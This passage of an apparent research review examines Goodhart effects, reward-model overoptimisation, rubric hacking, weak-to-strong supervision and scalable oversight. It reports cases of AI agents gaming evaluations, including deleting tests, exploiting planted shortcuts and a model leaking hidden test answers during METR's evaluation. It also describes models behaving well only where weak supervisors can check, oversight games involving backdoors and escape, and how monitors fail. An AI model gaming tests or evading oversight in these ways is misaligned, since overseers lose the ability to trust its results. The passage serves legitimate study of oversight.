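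The highest of 100 standard normal values is 2.51 on average. With ρ = 0.5, the chosen report is therefore about 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical one, compared with 2.51 for a perfect grader. A perfect grader needs about six reports to gain 1.25. The imperfect grader would need about two million to match a perfect grader's choice from 100.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) simulated this model with up to 4,096 candidates. At 4,096, a grader with ρ = 0.5 achieved 50.2% of a perfect grader's gain, almost exactly as the formula predicts. That gain is about 1.8, compared with 1.25 from 100 candidates, so using 41 times as many candidates adds little. But the gain never falls, so under these assumptions searching harder is wasteful rather than harmful.

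Real graders do not follow the formula exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar also scored small programs by their surface features, and the scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the results of running the programs. The programs chosen from 4,096 candidates did only 32% as well as the best available. In a simpler programming language, the quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell, although its score kept rising. A low correlation can also understate how well a grader chooses. One language model judged Python programs without running them, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results. Its choices from 32 candidates still did 74% as well as the best ones, because it was good at ranking the top candidates.

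### When the largest error wins

The formula assumes normal errors, which are rarely extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when extreme errors are more common. They modeled the score as true quality plus an independent error, and considered only results scoring above a threshold. If errors are normal and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of these results grows without bound as the threshold rises. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. If errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to that of unselected results, so the benefit of selection disappears.

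For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for x above 1. Among 10,000 candidates, the largest error is typically around 100, often tens of points larger than the next. If true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, even the best of the 10,000 is only about 4 points above average. The candidate with the largest error therefore usually wins, and its quality is no better than a random candidate's.

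Developers often try to prevent this by penalising a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty cannot rule out the problem when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives an answer with a mistaken reward of 10,000 once in 100 million attempts. A trained model that gives it once in 1,000 attempts raises its average reward by about 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.01, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100 selection. The penalty hardly affects the trained model, yet 999 in 1,000 of its answers are no better than before.

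Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found that the scores mostly appeared light-tailed. This is encouraging, but light tails are enough only if the error is independent of quality. Suppose a grader judges excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but a score above 6 almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large error in its favor, because only about one answer in a billion is actually that good.

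Selection can also be worse than no selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and gives a case in which true quality collapses faster when the errors have a somewhat lighter, though still heavy, tail. An overseer therefore cannot judge the risk from the size of the errors alone.

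### Leaving something out

A specification can also measure some qualities perfectly and omit others, as the rubric for the baby's fever omitted getting medical help. Suppose a system has 100 hours to prepare a report. The report's completeness is the square root of the hours spent gathering material, its accuracy is the square root of the hours spent checking, and its true value is the sum of the two. The specification measures only completeness.

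| Hours gathering | Hours checking | Score (completeness) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Moving hours from checking to gathering improves the report until the midpoint, then makes it worse, although the score continues to rise. In a similar example from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the designers of a recommendation system value four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, varied content and community well-being. Whichever two they include in the objective, optimisation eventually leaves them worse off than at the start.

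Their general theorem makes these assumptions:

- The person values every attribute and always prefers more of each, but the specification covers only some of them.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so lowering one always makes room to raise another.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level of value chosen beforehand. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given value is compact.)
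- An omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious harm.
- The system continues until the specified objective is as high as it can go.

Under these conditions, the final result can be arbitrarily bad. In the table, accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the loss is modest. If fabricating findings saved a little more time and could lower accuracy to −50, the same search would end with a true value of about −40.

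The theorem applies to the end of an unlimited search. A limited search can still be worthwhile, as the first two rows of the table show, but a more capable system may reach the harmful part of the search sooner.

Small mistakes in what a specification does mention can also have large effects. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the designer gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate stage that is useful only for getting to the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points but takes 1,000 steps to reach again each time, so pursuing it earns an average of about 0.1 points per step. If waiting at the intermediate stage earns 5 points per step, the best policy under the written reward is to wait there forever.

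### Why contracts between people usually work

Economists and lawyers have studied incomplete instructions for decades in the form of contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete because it does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that nobody writes complete contracts because people cannot foresee everything, drafting and enforcement cost money, and some outcomes are impossible to verify. The paper argues that AI designers leave rewards incomplete for much the same reasons, so errors in rewards are routine.

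Human contracts work despite their gaps because the parties do not rely on the wording alone. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because courts, customs and the worker's own conscience supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving the boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase.

Economists have also found that weaker rewards for the measurable part of a job can improve the work overall. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may spend less time teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may therefore produce better teaching.

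### Training against learned scores and rubrics

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a learned score fails under optimisation. A reward model is a network fitted to human comparisons, like the one in the backflip experiment. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of people to label the data for smaller ones. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and checked them with the large one. As optimisation continued, the large model's ratings rose and then fell.

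For best-of-N selection, a simple formula fitted these ratings:

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The rating peaks at d = α/(2β), halfway to the distance at which the entire gain has disappeared. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since fitted a law that takes the amount of preference data into account, using a larger model in the human role.

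Reward model errors that are normally distributed and independent of true quality cannot explain a fall in that quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, because optimisation finds features that the reward model gives high scores to but people do not like.

Rubrics can fail in the same way. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall when models trained on rubric scores face tasks unlike those in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a grader that misapplies the rubric from a rubric that omits something important as possible causes.

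One experiment trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then reviewed the criteria for which the trained model had newly gained credit. With the weak grader, the share of these credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

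Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an unstated point as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader eventually lost a quarter of its improvement.

Using a stronger grader did not fix the rubrics themselves. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This closely resembles the report with no hours left for checking. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models as judges in both comparisons, however, and neither panel's verdict measures quality with certainty.

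### Agents that exploit their tests

A model that can run code and edit files has more ways to pass tests without doing the task, such as deleting a test that fails. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects this by altering tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail the altered tests, so any pass shows that the agent violated the instructions.

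A language model has read enough human writing to recognise that a user did not want a test deleted, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) shows that recognising an implied requirement does not guarantee that a model will follow it as a human worker would. Seven leading agents worked on machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of the runs. Instructions that stressed valid results reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. The tasks were artificial, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary work.

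*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that leading coding models differ in whether, how often and how far they exploit their tests. Some exploited the tests even after recognising that they were in a benchmark.

Such behaviour can make a model's abilities impossible to measure. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. On one task, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

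METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if it counted these attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several informative long tasks then had no data. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Passing the test no longer showed that the model had done the task, so the result also depended on judging which methods were legitimate.

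### Revising, checking and stopping

The most direct remedy is to revise the specification as failures appear. In the report example, an extra hour of gathering material initially adds about 0.16 to the report's true value, while an hour of checking adds 0.05. An objective that includes only completeness is therefore useful at the start. Once both activities have received 50 hours, the overseer should change the objective.

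Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough steps improve the true value if the objective contains the attributes that currently matter most and the system makes no wasteful changes. The overseer must therefore know which attributes matter most and intervene before the system has moved too far, which is hard for someone who cannot assess accuracy.

Real outcomes can sometimes correct an incomplete specification. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a small model to write Python programs, using four sources of reward. The true quality scores in the table come from running the programs against their tests.

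| Source of the reward | True quality at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Learned score, never updated | 0.06 |
| Learned score, updated with another model's judgements | 0.29 |
| Learned score, updated with test results for 10% of programs | 0.40 |
| Test results for every program | 0.46 |

True quality reached 0.62 before collapsing when the score was never updated. Occasional test results prevented most of the damage and worked better than the same number of judgements from a language model. These figures come from a single run of each method and assume that the tests measure true quality accurately. Many tasks have no equivalent of running the program.

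*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses how easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one, and one alternative it considers is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. None of these methods can add an important quality to a rubric unless a person or model in the process notices that it is missing.

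Held-out checks keep part of the evaluation hidden from the system. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), agents can read the scorer in their workspace and sometimes edit it. A separate evaluator then recalculates the result on data the agents cannot access. This can expose a system that tampered with the scorer or fitted its answer to the visible data. But if both scorers measure only completeness, both will give a high score to a complete but inaccurate report. Developers can also make a held-out check less reliable by repeatedly choosing the model that does best on it, because they are then selecting models for their score on that check.

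Another option is to optimise less. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not achieve higher true ratings at a given distance from the original model. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training score may keep rising after quality has begun to fall.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that does not require a stronger judge. They ask the trained model to answer with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it is to give the same answers without the rubric. When this gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning what the rubric requires. The gap closely followed the stronger judges' rubric scores in all four training runs. But those judges used the same rubric, so the gap does not show what the rubric leaves out.

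### Treating the specification as evidence

The system could also treat its instructions as evidence of what the designer wanted, instead of following them literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) develops this idea by assuming that the designer chose a written reward because it led to good behaviour in the training situations. The system works out which true objectives could have led to that choice and avoids situations that those objectives rate differently.

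For example, a designer trains a delivery robot in a park with paths and grass, and the written reward penalises distance and walking on grass. The robot later encounters ice. Read literally, the reward includes no penalty for crossing ice, but the park had no ice, so the designer would have written the same reward even if crossing it were very harmful. If the robot assigns a 10% chance to an objective with a 100-point penalty for crossing, the expected penalty is at least 10 points, so a detour with a 5-point penalty is better.

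According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the method reduced reward hacking in experiments. It comes closer to how a human worker fills gaps in a contract, but it needs a set of possible objectives that includes the right one. It also depends on the designer's competence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment. An overseer who cannot tell good results from bad ones may have approved a reward that already failed there, and the system would then draw the wrong conclusion from it.

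### Does the overseer's weakness matter?

The theorem on omitted attributes applies whether or not the overseer can do the task, so an incomplete specification fails in the same way for an expert and a novice once a system optimises it hard enough. For example, an expert who forgets to mention accuracy gets the same inaccurate report as a novice who makes the same omission.

An overseer's weakness matters more when errors come from judging results. In the best-of-100 example, raising the grader's correlation with quality from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the expected gain from 1.25 to 2.0. Reddy M and Karmakar observed a similar advantage for a stronger judge with real models. As the number of Python programs to choose from rose from 2 to 32, the quality of the weaker judge's choices fell from 84% to 73% of the best available. The quality of the stronger judge's choices fell from 86% to 82%, a change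 too small to distinguish from chance.

The strength of the system being optimised had less effect in comparable experiments. Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap between apparent and true quality in models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern of exploitation in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. But these models only wrote text. An agent with access to files and programs can also look for faults in the test itself, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

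The overseer's ability also determines what happens after a failure. An expert who reads an inaccurate report may notice the errors, add accuracy to the specification and try again. An overseer who sees only that the report is complete has no reason to revise the specification, unless another person, a model or a later event reveals the problem.

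## Experiments with weaker models as critics, judges and rubric writers

How much an overseer's weakness matters in practice depends on whether it has to give the correct answers itself, judge a stronger system's answers, suggest how to improve them, or write the specification. Experiments in which a weaker model gives or judges answers are much easier to find than ones in which it writes the specification.

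### Labels from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues tested whether a strong model could outperform a weaker one after training on the weaker model's labels (answers treated as correct during training). According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a model at about the level of GPT-4 that learned only from one at about the level of GPT-2 recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

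Researchers express this as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the same strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

A strong student model can outperform its weaker teacher because it already knows much of what the task requires. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) mathematically models training on the teacher's labels as drawing out this knowledge. Suppose a teacher sorts product reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and mislabels a random 20% of them. No simple rule predicts these mistakes, so the student does best by learning what makes a review favourable. If the teacher instead mislabels every sarcastic review, a strong student can learn that pattern too and repeat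 the mistake.

Students trained by weak teachers usually perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that this gap is persistent. When new data differ from the old, the teacher's confident but wrong labels can completely disrupt the student's learning.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

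The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive the PGR, which depends on those labels. An overseer without correct labels could not run this search. The agents also found shortcuts that bypassed the teacher, such as noticing on a mathematics task that the most common answer was often right. One of their methods worked on both mathematics and programming, while another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers adapted a leading method to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

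Some teachers described as "weak" are smaller than their students but start out better at the task. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model that specialised in mathematics taught a larger student, whose score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 38.9% to 56.5%. The small model scored 51.8%.

A strong student may also behave well only where its teacher can judge it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which strong models satisfied their weak supervisors on prompts the supervisors understood but remained misaligned on other prompts. Leike had raised the same concern about systems that know which tasks their overseers can check.

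These teachers supply examples without having to specify what makes an answer correct. The experimenters already have a standard for correctness, because they need correct labels to calculate the ceiling.

### Verdicts on a stronger model's answers

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weak language models as judges and compared debate with simpler arrangements on many tasks. In one such arrangement, open consultancy, a single strong model chooses an answer and argues for it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) reports that both studies found open consultancy hard to beat reliably.

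In their own two experiments, the judges were people. The first experiment had 192 participants and used questions that were difficult without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of these questions correctly. All the participants could talk to the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made no overall difference to accuracy, although it helped when the model was wrong. In the second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

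Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outscored both the model and unaided people. On the MMLU questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

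Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 47.5%. A model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the pair scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%, although the person has not judged any of the model's arguments. Once the model can answer every question that the person can, the pair no longer scores higher than the model alone.

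A group of unreliable judges may do better than any one of them. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write many answers to each question and used a combination of verifiers to choose one. They define the generation-verification gap as the share of questions with at least one correct candidate, minus the share for which the verifiers choose a correct one. The term usually refers to a comparison of checking with producing.

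Some verifiers are much better than others, so a plain average of their scores gives the bad ones too much influence. The researchers' method, Weaver, estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. In a simplified version, half of the answers are correct, and each verifier is as accurate on correct answers as on incorrect ones. Two verifiers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ that make independent mistakes then agree with probability

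a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Three verifiers give three such equations. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If all three are better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. This calculation doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. In practice, Weaver also uses labels for about 1% of the test set, partly to estimate how often the answers are correct.

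The calculation gives badly wrong accuracies if the verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose the first two are copies of a model that is right 70% of the time, and the third is right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third verifier on 66% of answers. The equations then give the copies an accuracy of 100% and the third verifier an accuracy of 66%.

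On reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average, an improvement of 14.5% over taking the first answer. However, its verifiers had 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, so some were as large as the model whose answers they judged. They were weak in that they were unreliable, but they were not necessarily less capable than that model.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a check in which a second model reads the first model's answer and the researchers calculate how improbable that answer is under the second model. They measured how often a wrong answer was ranked as more suspect than a right one, where chance is 0.5. On MMLU, the check scored 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

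They also had the second model answer each question itself and compared the two answers. For pairs of models with clearly different accuracy, this comparison scored 0.90 on school mathematics problems, while the check that takes less compute scored 0.62. Asking the second model directly whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60. The best check on these problems therefore required a second model that could solve them itself.

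Every verifier in the study was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the study did not test weaker ones. But the results for two models of almost equal accuracy are discouraging. On one set of trivia questions, the check that required less computation scored 0.42, which is worse than chance.

### Overseers with an opponent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied models that try to defeat their overseers. They had language models play four games against each other and rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent. They used Elo ratings, which were developed for chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

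1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so an opponent rated 400 points higher should win ten games out of eleven.

The researchers then fitted lines showing how skill in each game depends on general ability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher than the overseer.

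| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret opponent in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault that the opponent put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

A judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time, so the figure for debate is much less impressive than it looks.

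The estimates account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller gaps in strength between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues used the number of stages that worked best for each game.

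Whether general ability helped the overseer or the opponent more depended on the game. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning arguments. In the programming game, general ability helped opponents more, but only because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Overseers were no worse at detecting working faults from stronger models than from weaker ones.

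The percentages are extrapolations from simplified games. The opponents misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and people could often see the hidden faults easily. The rules of each game also defined success for the overseers, an advantage that many real overseers lack.

### Critiques that do not have to find the error

Jin and colleagues propose an easier role for the weaker model. As a critic, it may help without solving the problem or deciding whether an answer is right, for instance by suggesting that the stronger model check a missing condition. In their experiment, the stronger model answered a question, the weaker model critiqued the answer, and the stronger model revised it using the critique. They repeated this up to 16 times per question.

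The experiments used GPQA Diamond, the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, and 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. On GPQA and IFEval, a version of Phi-4 with 3.8 billion parameters criticised one with 14 billion. On AIME, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B. The 16-attempt columns count a question as solved if any of the 16 final answers is correct.

| Benchmark | Strong model alone, 1 attempt | With weak critiques, 1 attempt | Strong model alone, 16 attempts | With weak critiques, 16 attempts |
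|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The AIME critic solved 40% of the problems in a single attempt, so it was clearly weaker than the model it criticised. But the improvement on AIME was only two problems out of 60 in both comparisons.

The 16-attempt scores depend on the variety of the answers as well as their accuracy. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. If critiques only made the strong model change its answer more often, its 16-attempt score on GPQA could still rise. The single-attempt gain on GPQA, which does not have this problem, is only 1.5 percentage points.

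The comparison also lacks a baseline in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique, so some of the improvement may come simply from a second attempt with the first answer in view. Jin and colleagues reran the revisions with critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. On IFEval, the strong model still scored 88.0% over 16 attempts, keeping almost four-fifths of the gain from ordinary critiques, which supports this explanation. On GPQA, the bad critiques removed the gain entirely, so the content of a critique seems to matter more there. However, this test used one critique for all 16 answers, which may itself have reduced their variety.

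The researchers then trained the strong model to improve without a critic. The strong model wrote eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticised them. Training then brought the probabilities that the strong model assigned to each next word without a critique closer to those it assigned when it could see one.

On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. A separate experiment used smaller Qwen models and 121 GPQA questions that were not in the training data. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. An overseer would have to know the correct answers to stop at the peak.

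The training method itself needs those answers, because it keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance. An overseer would need the answer key to apply this filter, and could use that key to reward correct answers directly instead. The filter also keeps critiques of answers that were already correct, provided the revision is correct too. The reported results compare the trained model with the same model before training, so they do not separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of the answer key.

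### Specifications from weaker authors

There is much less evidence on weaker models as writers of specifications. In the closest experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model each time but varied which model wrote the rubrics. The models in the table wrote their rubrics without seeing a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and the scores are again on HealthBench.

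| Author of the rubrics | Trained model's score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 31.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 31.1% |

The rubric writer's ability made surprisingly little difference. Training without a rubric gave 23.9%, and rubrics from the smallest writer achieved nearly four-fifths of the improvement over that baseline that GPT-4o's rubrics did. The choice among these writers mattered no more than access to a reference answer.

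This result is encouraging for weaker overseers, but no rubric writer was clearly weaker than the model in training, since even the smallest writer was the same size as that model. The grader was also more capable than the smallest writer and could have used its own medical knowledge to fill gaps in a vague rubric.

Another result suggests that a weaker author might not anticipate a model's specific mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues removed every criterion about common mistakes from a set of model-written rubrics, and the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the removed criteria were not specific enough, because predicting how a model will fail often takes human intuition and expertise.

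*Writer-R1* (2026) comes closer to pairing a weak rubric author with a strong worker. Larger DeepSeek models revised their writing using rubrics from a model with 4 billion parameters. The revisions scored at least as well as those guided by human-written rubrics, but a critic model gave the scores, so expert readers might not agree.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compares two kinds of rubric for sections of research papers. Rubrics written with the original human text in view were better at distinguishing it from a model's version than rubrics written from the context alone. An overseer who can't do the task usually has to write rubrics from the context alone.

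A weak rubric writer could also improve along with the system. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model in training takes over from a stronger model and writes its own rubrics. Each version writes the rubrics used to train the next, so the writer is never more than one version behind the system.

### A direct test of the question

A direct test would need weaker overseers to write specifications, a stronger system to optimise against them, and experts to judge the results independently. The task would be one that experts can judge but novices cannot do, such as designing a clinical trial. The researchers would recruit writers ranging from novices to specialists and have each attempt the task first, to measure their ability. The writers would then write specifications for new cases, without seeing any results or a reference answer. Models of different sizes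 could write specifications under the same conditions.

One strong system would produce results for every specification. It would choose the best of 1, 16 and 256 candidates, because a specification may work in a small search but fail in a larger one. Experts who wrote none of the specifications would then rate the results without seeing the specifications or knowing who wrote them.

The researchers could summarise the ratings in the same way as PGR. Suppose the average rating is 5 out of 10 when the system has only the original request, 7 with experts' specifications and 6.5 with novices'. The novices' specifications then achieve 75% of the gain from the experts' specifications.

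The grader that applies the specifications could distort the comparison in two ways. If a novice writes "the trial must have enough patients", a capable grader may work out the right number itself and hide the novice's ignorance. To detect this, the researchers could give the grader a specification written for a different trial and see whether it still picks good designs. A grader can also fail to enforce a good specification, as Zhang and colleagues found. Experts should review a sample of the grader's verdicts so that the researchers do not blame the specification's author for the grader's mistakes.

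People who can do a task usually also know what its results are for, so the experiment should separate these two kinds of knowledge. It could include people who use trial results but have never designed a trial, such as hospital managers who decide which treatments to buy. They are like Aristotle's householder, who can judge a house because he lives in it, even though he is not a builder.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If experts prefer one set of results 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Detecting a 55% preference would take about 800. The experiment would also need many authors at each level of ability, because one author's blind spots can affect everything they write.

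The experiment would strongly support the claim that weaker overseers can specify tasks they cannot perform if novices' specifications kept most of the gain from experts' specifications even with 256 candidates, and if the writers' own scores on the task did little to predict the quality of the results. The claim would lose support if quality fell steadily as the writers' ability fell. The worst outcome would be for novices' specifications to help with 16 candidates but do net harm with 256, because testing them only in a small search would mislead an overseer. If the managers did nearly as well as the specialists while the novices did badly, knowing the purpose would matter more than being able to do the work. If a specification for the wrong trial worked as well as the right one, we would learn nothing about the writers from the experiment.

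The study of research plans by Goel and colleagues already had much of what this test needs, but its criteria came from finished papers. A practical first version of the test would repeat that study with criteria from people who had never written such a paper and had not seen the solutions.

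## Building oversight on specifications, and who checks the specification

No one has run that experiment yet, but several proposals already base oversight on specifications. Depending on the proposal, people check a project's recorded decisions, a formal definition of safety, the parts of a larger task, or a draft that the stronger system wrote.

### Reviewing decisions instead of changes

Once coding agents make changes faster than people can read them, reviewers can only look at a sample. *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, an October 2026 proposal, would have people review a project's decisions and contracts instead, while automatic checks compare every change with those documents. A decision record states a choice and the reasons for it. A contract describes the interface between two parts of the software, including the units of the data they exchange. The author expects people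 to still be able to judge these documents because they are short, stable and far fewer than the changes.

Suppose an agent switches a time limit from seconds to milliseconds in one part of a program and updates that part's tests, which pass. Another part still uses seconds, so it reads a 30-second limit as 30,000 seconds, or more than eight hours. If a contract specifies the unit, the automatic check flags the mismatch. The agent then has to restore the old unit or ask a person to approve a new version of the contract.

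The proposal includes a simple model of how many problems go undetected. Suppose each change relies on five recorded facts, and each fact has a 5% chance of being out of date, meaning its source has changed since anyone last verified it. Then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of changes rest on at least one outdated fact. In the model, reviewers can read 100 changes a week and catch 80% of the affected ones among them, while an automatic check covers every change and catches 90% of the affected ones.

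| Changes per week | Safeguard | Affected changes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | People read all of them | About 5 |
| 1,000 | People read 100 | About 208 |
| 1,000 | People read 100, and only 1% of facts are out of date | About 45 |
| 1,000 | An automatic check covers all of them | About 23 |

Nobody has measured these percentages, and some affected changes are harmless because the fact is still true. The last row also holds only if the check can identify outdated facts, because a change that agrees with an outdated contract will pass. Among 452 popular software projects on GitHub, 220 had files that brief coding agents. In the median file that named locations within the project, 9.5% to 22% of those locations matched nothing there, depending on the counting method.

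The proposal comes with a tool, OSTEON, but no evidence yet that it reduces errors. In the current version, an AI agent follows written instructions to compare changes with the project's decisions. People who stop reading the changes therefore depend on the agent's interpretation of the decisions as well as their own judgement in approving them.

### Proving that a system is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss serious failures. They want systems to come with mathematical guarantees, which require three components:

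- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves a limit on the probability that it fails.

One of their simpler examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification could list the forbidden sequences, and the world model might need to describe little more than the machine. The overseer would not need to understand the machine's software or the proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof.

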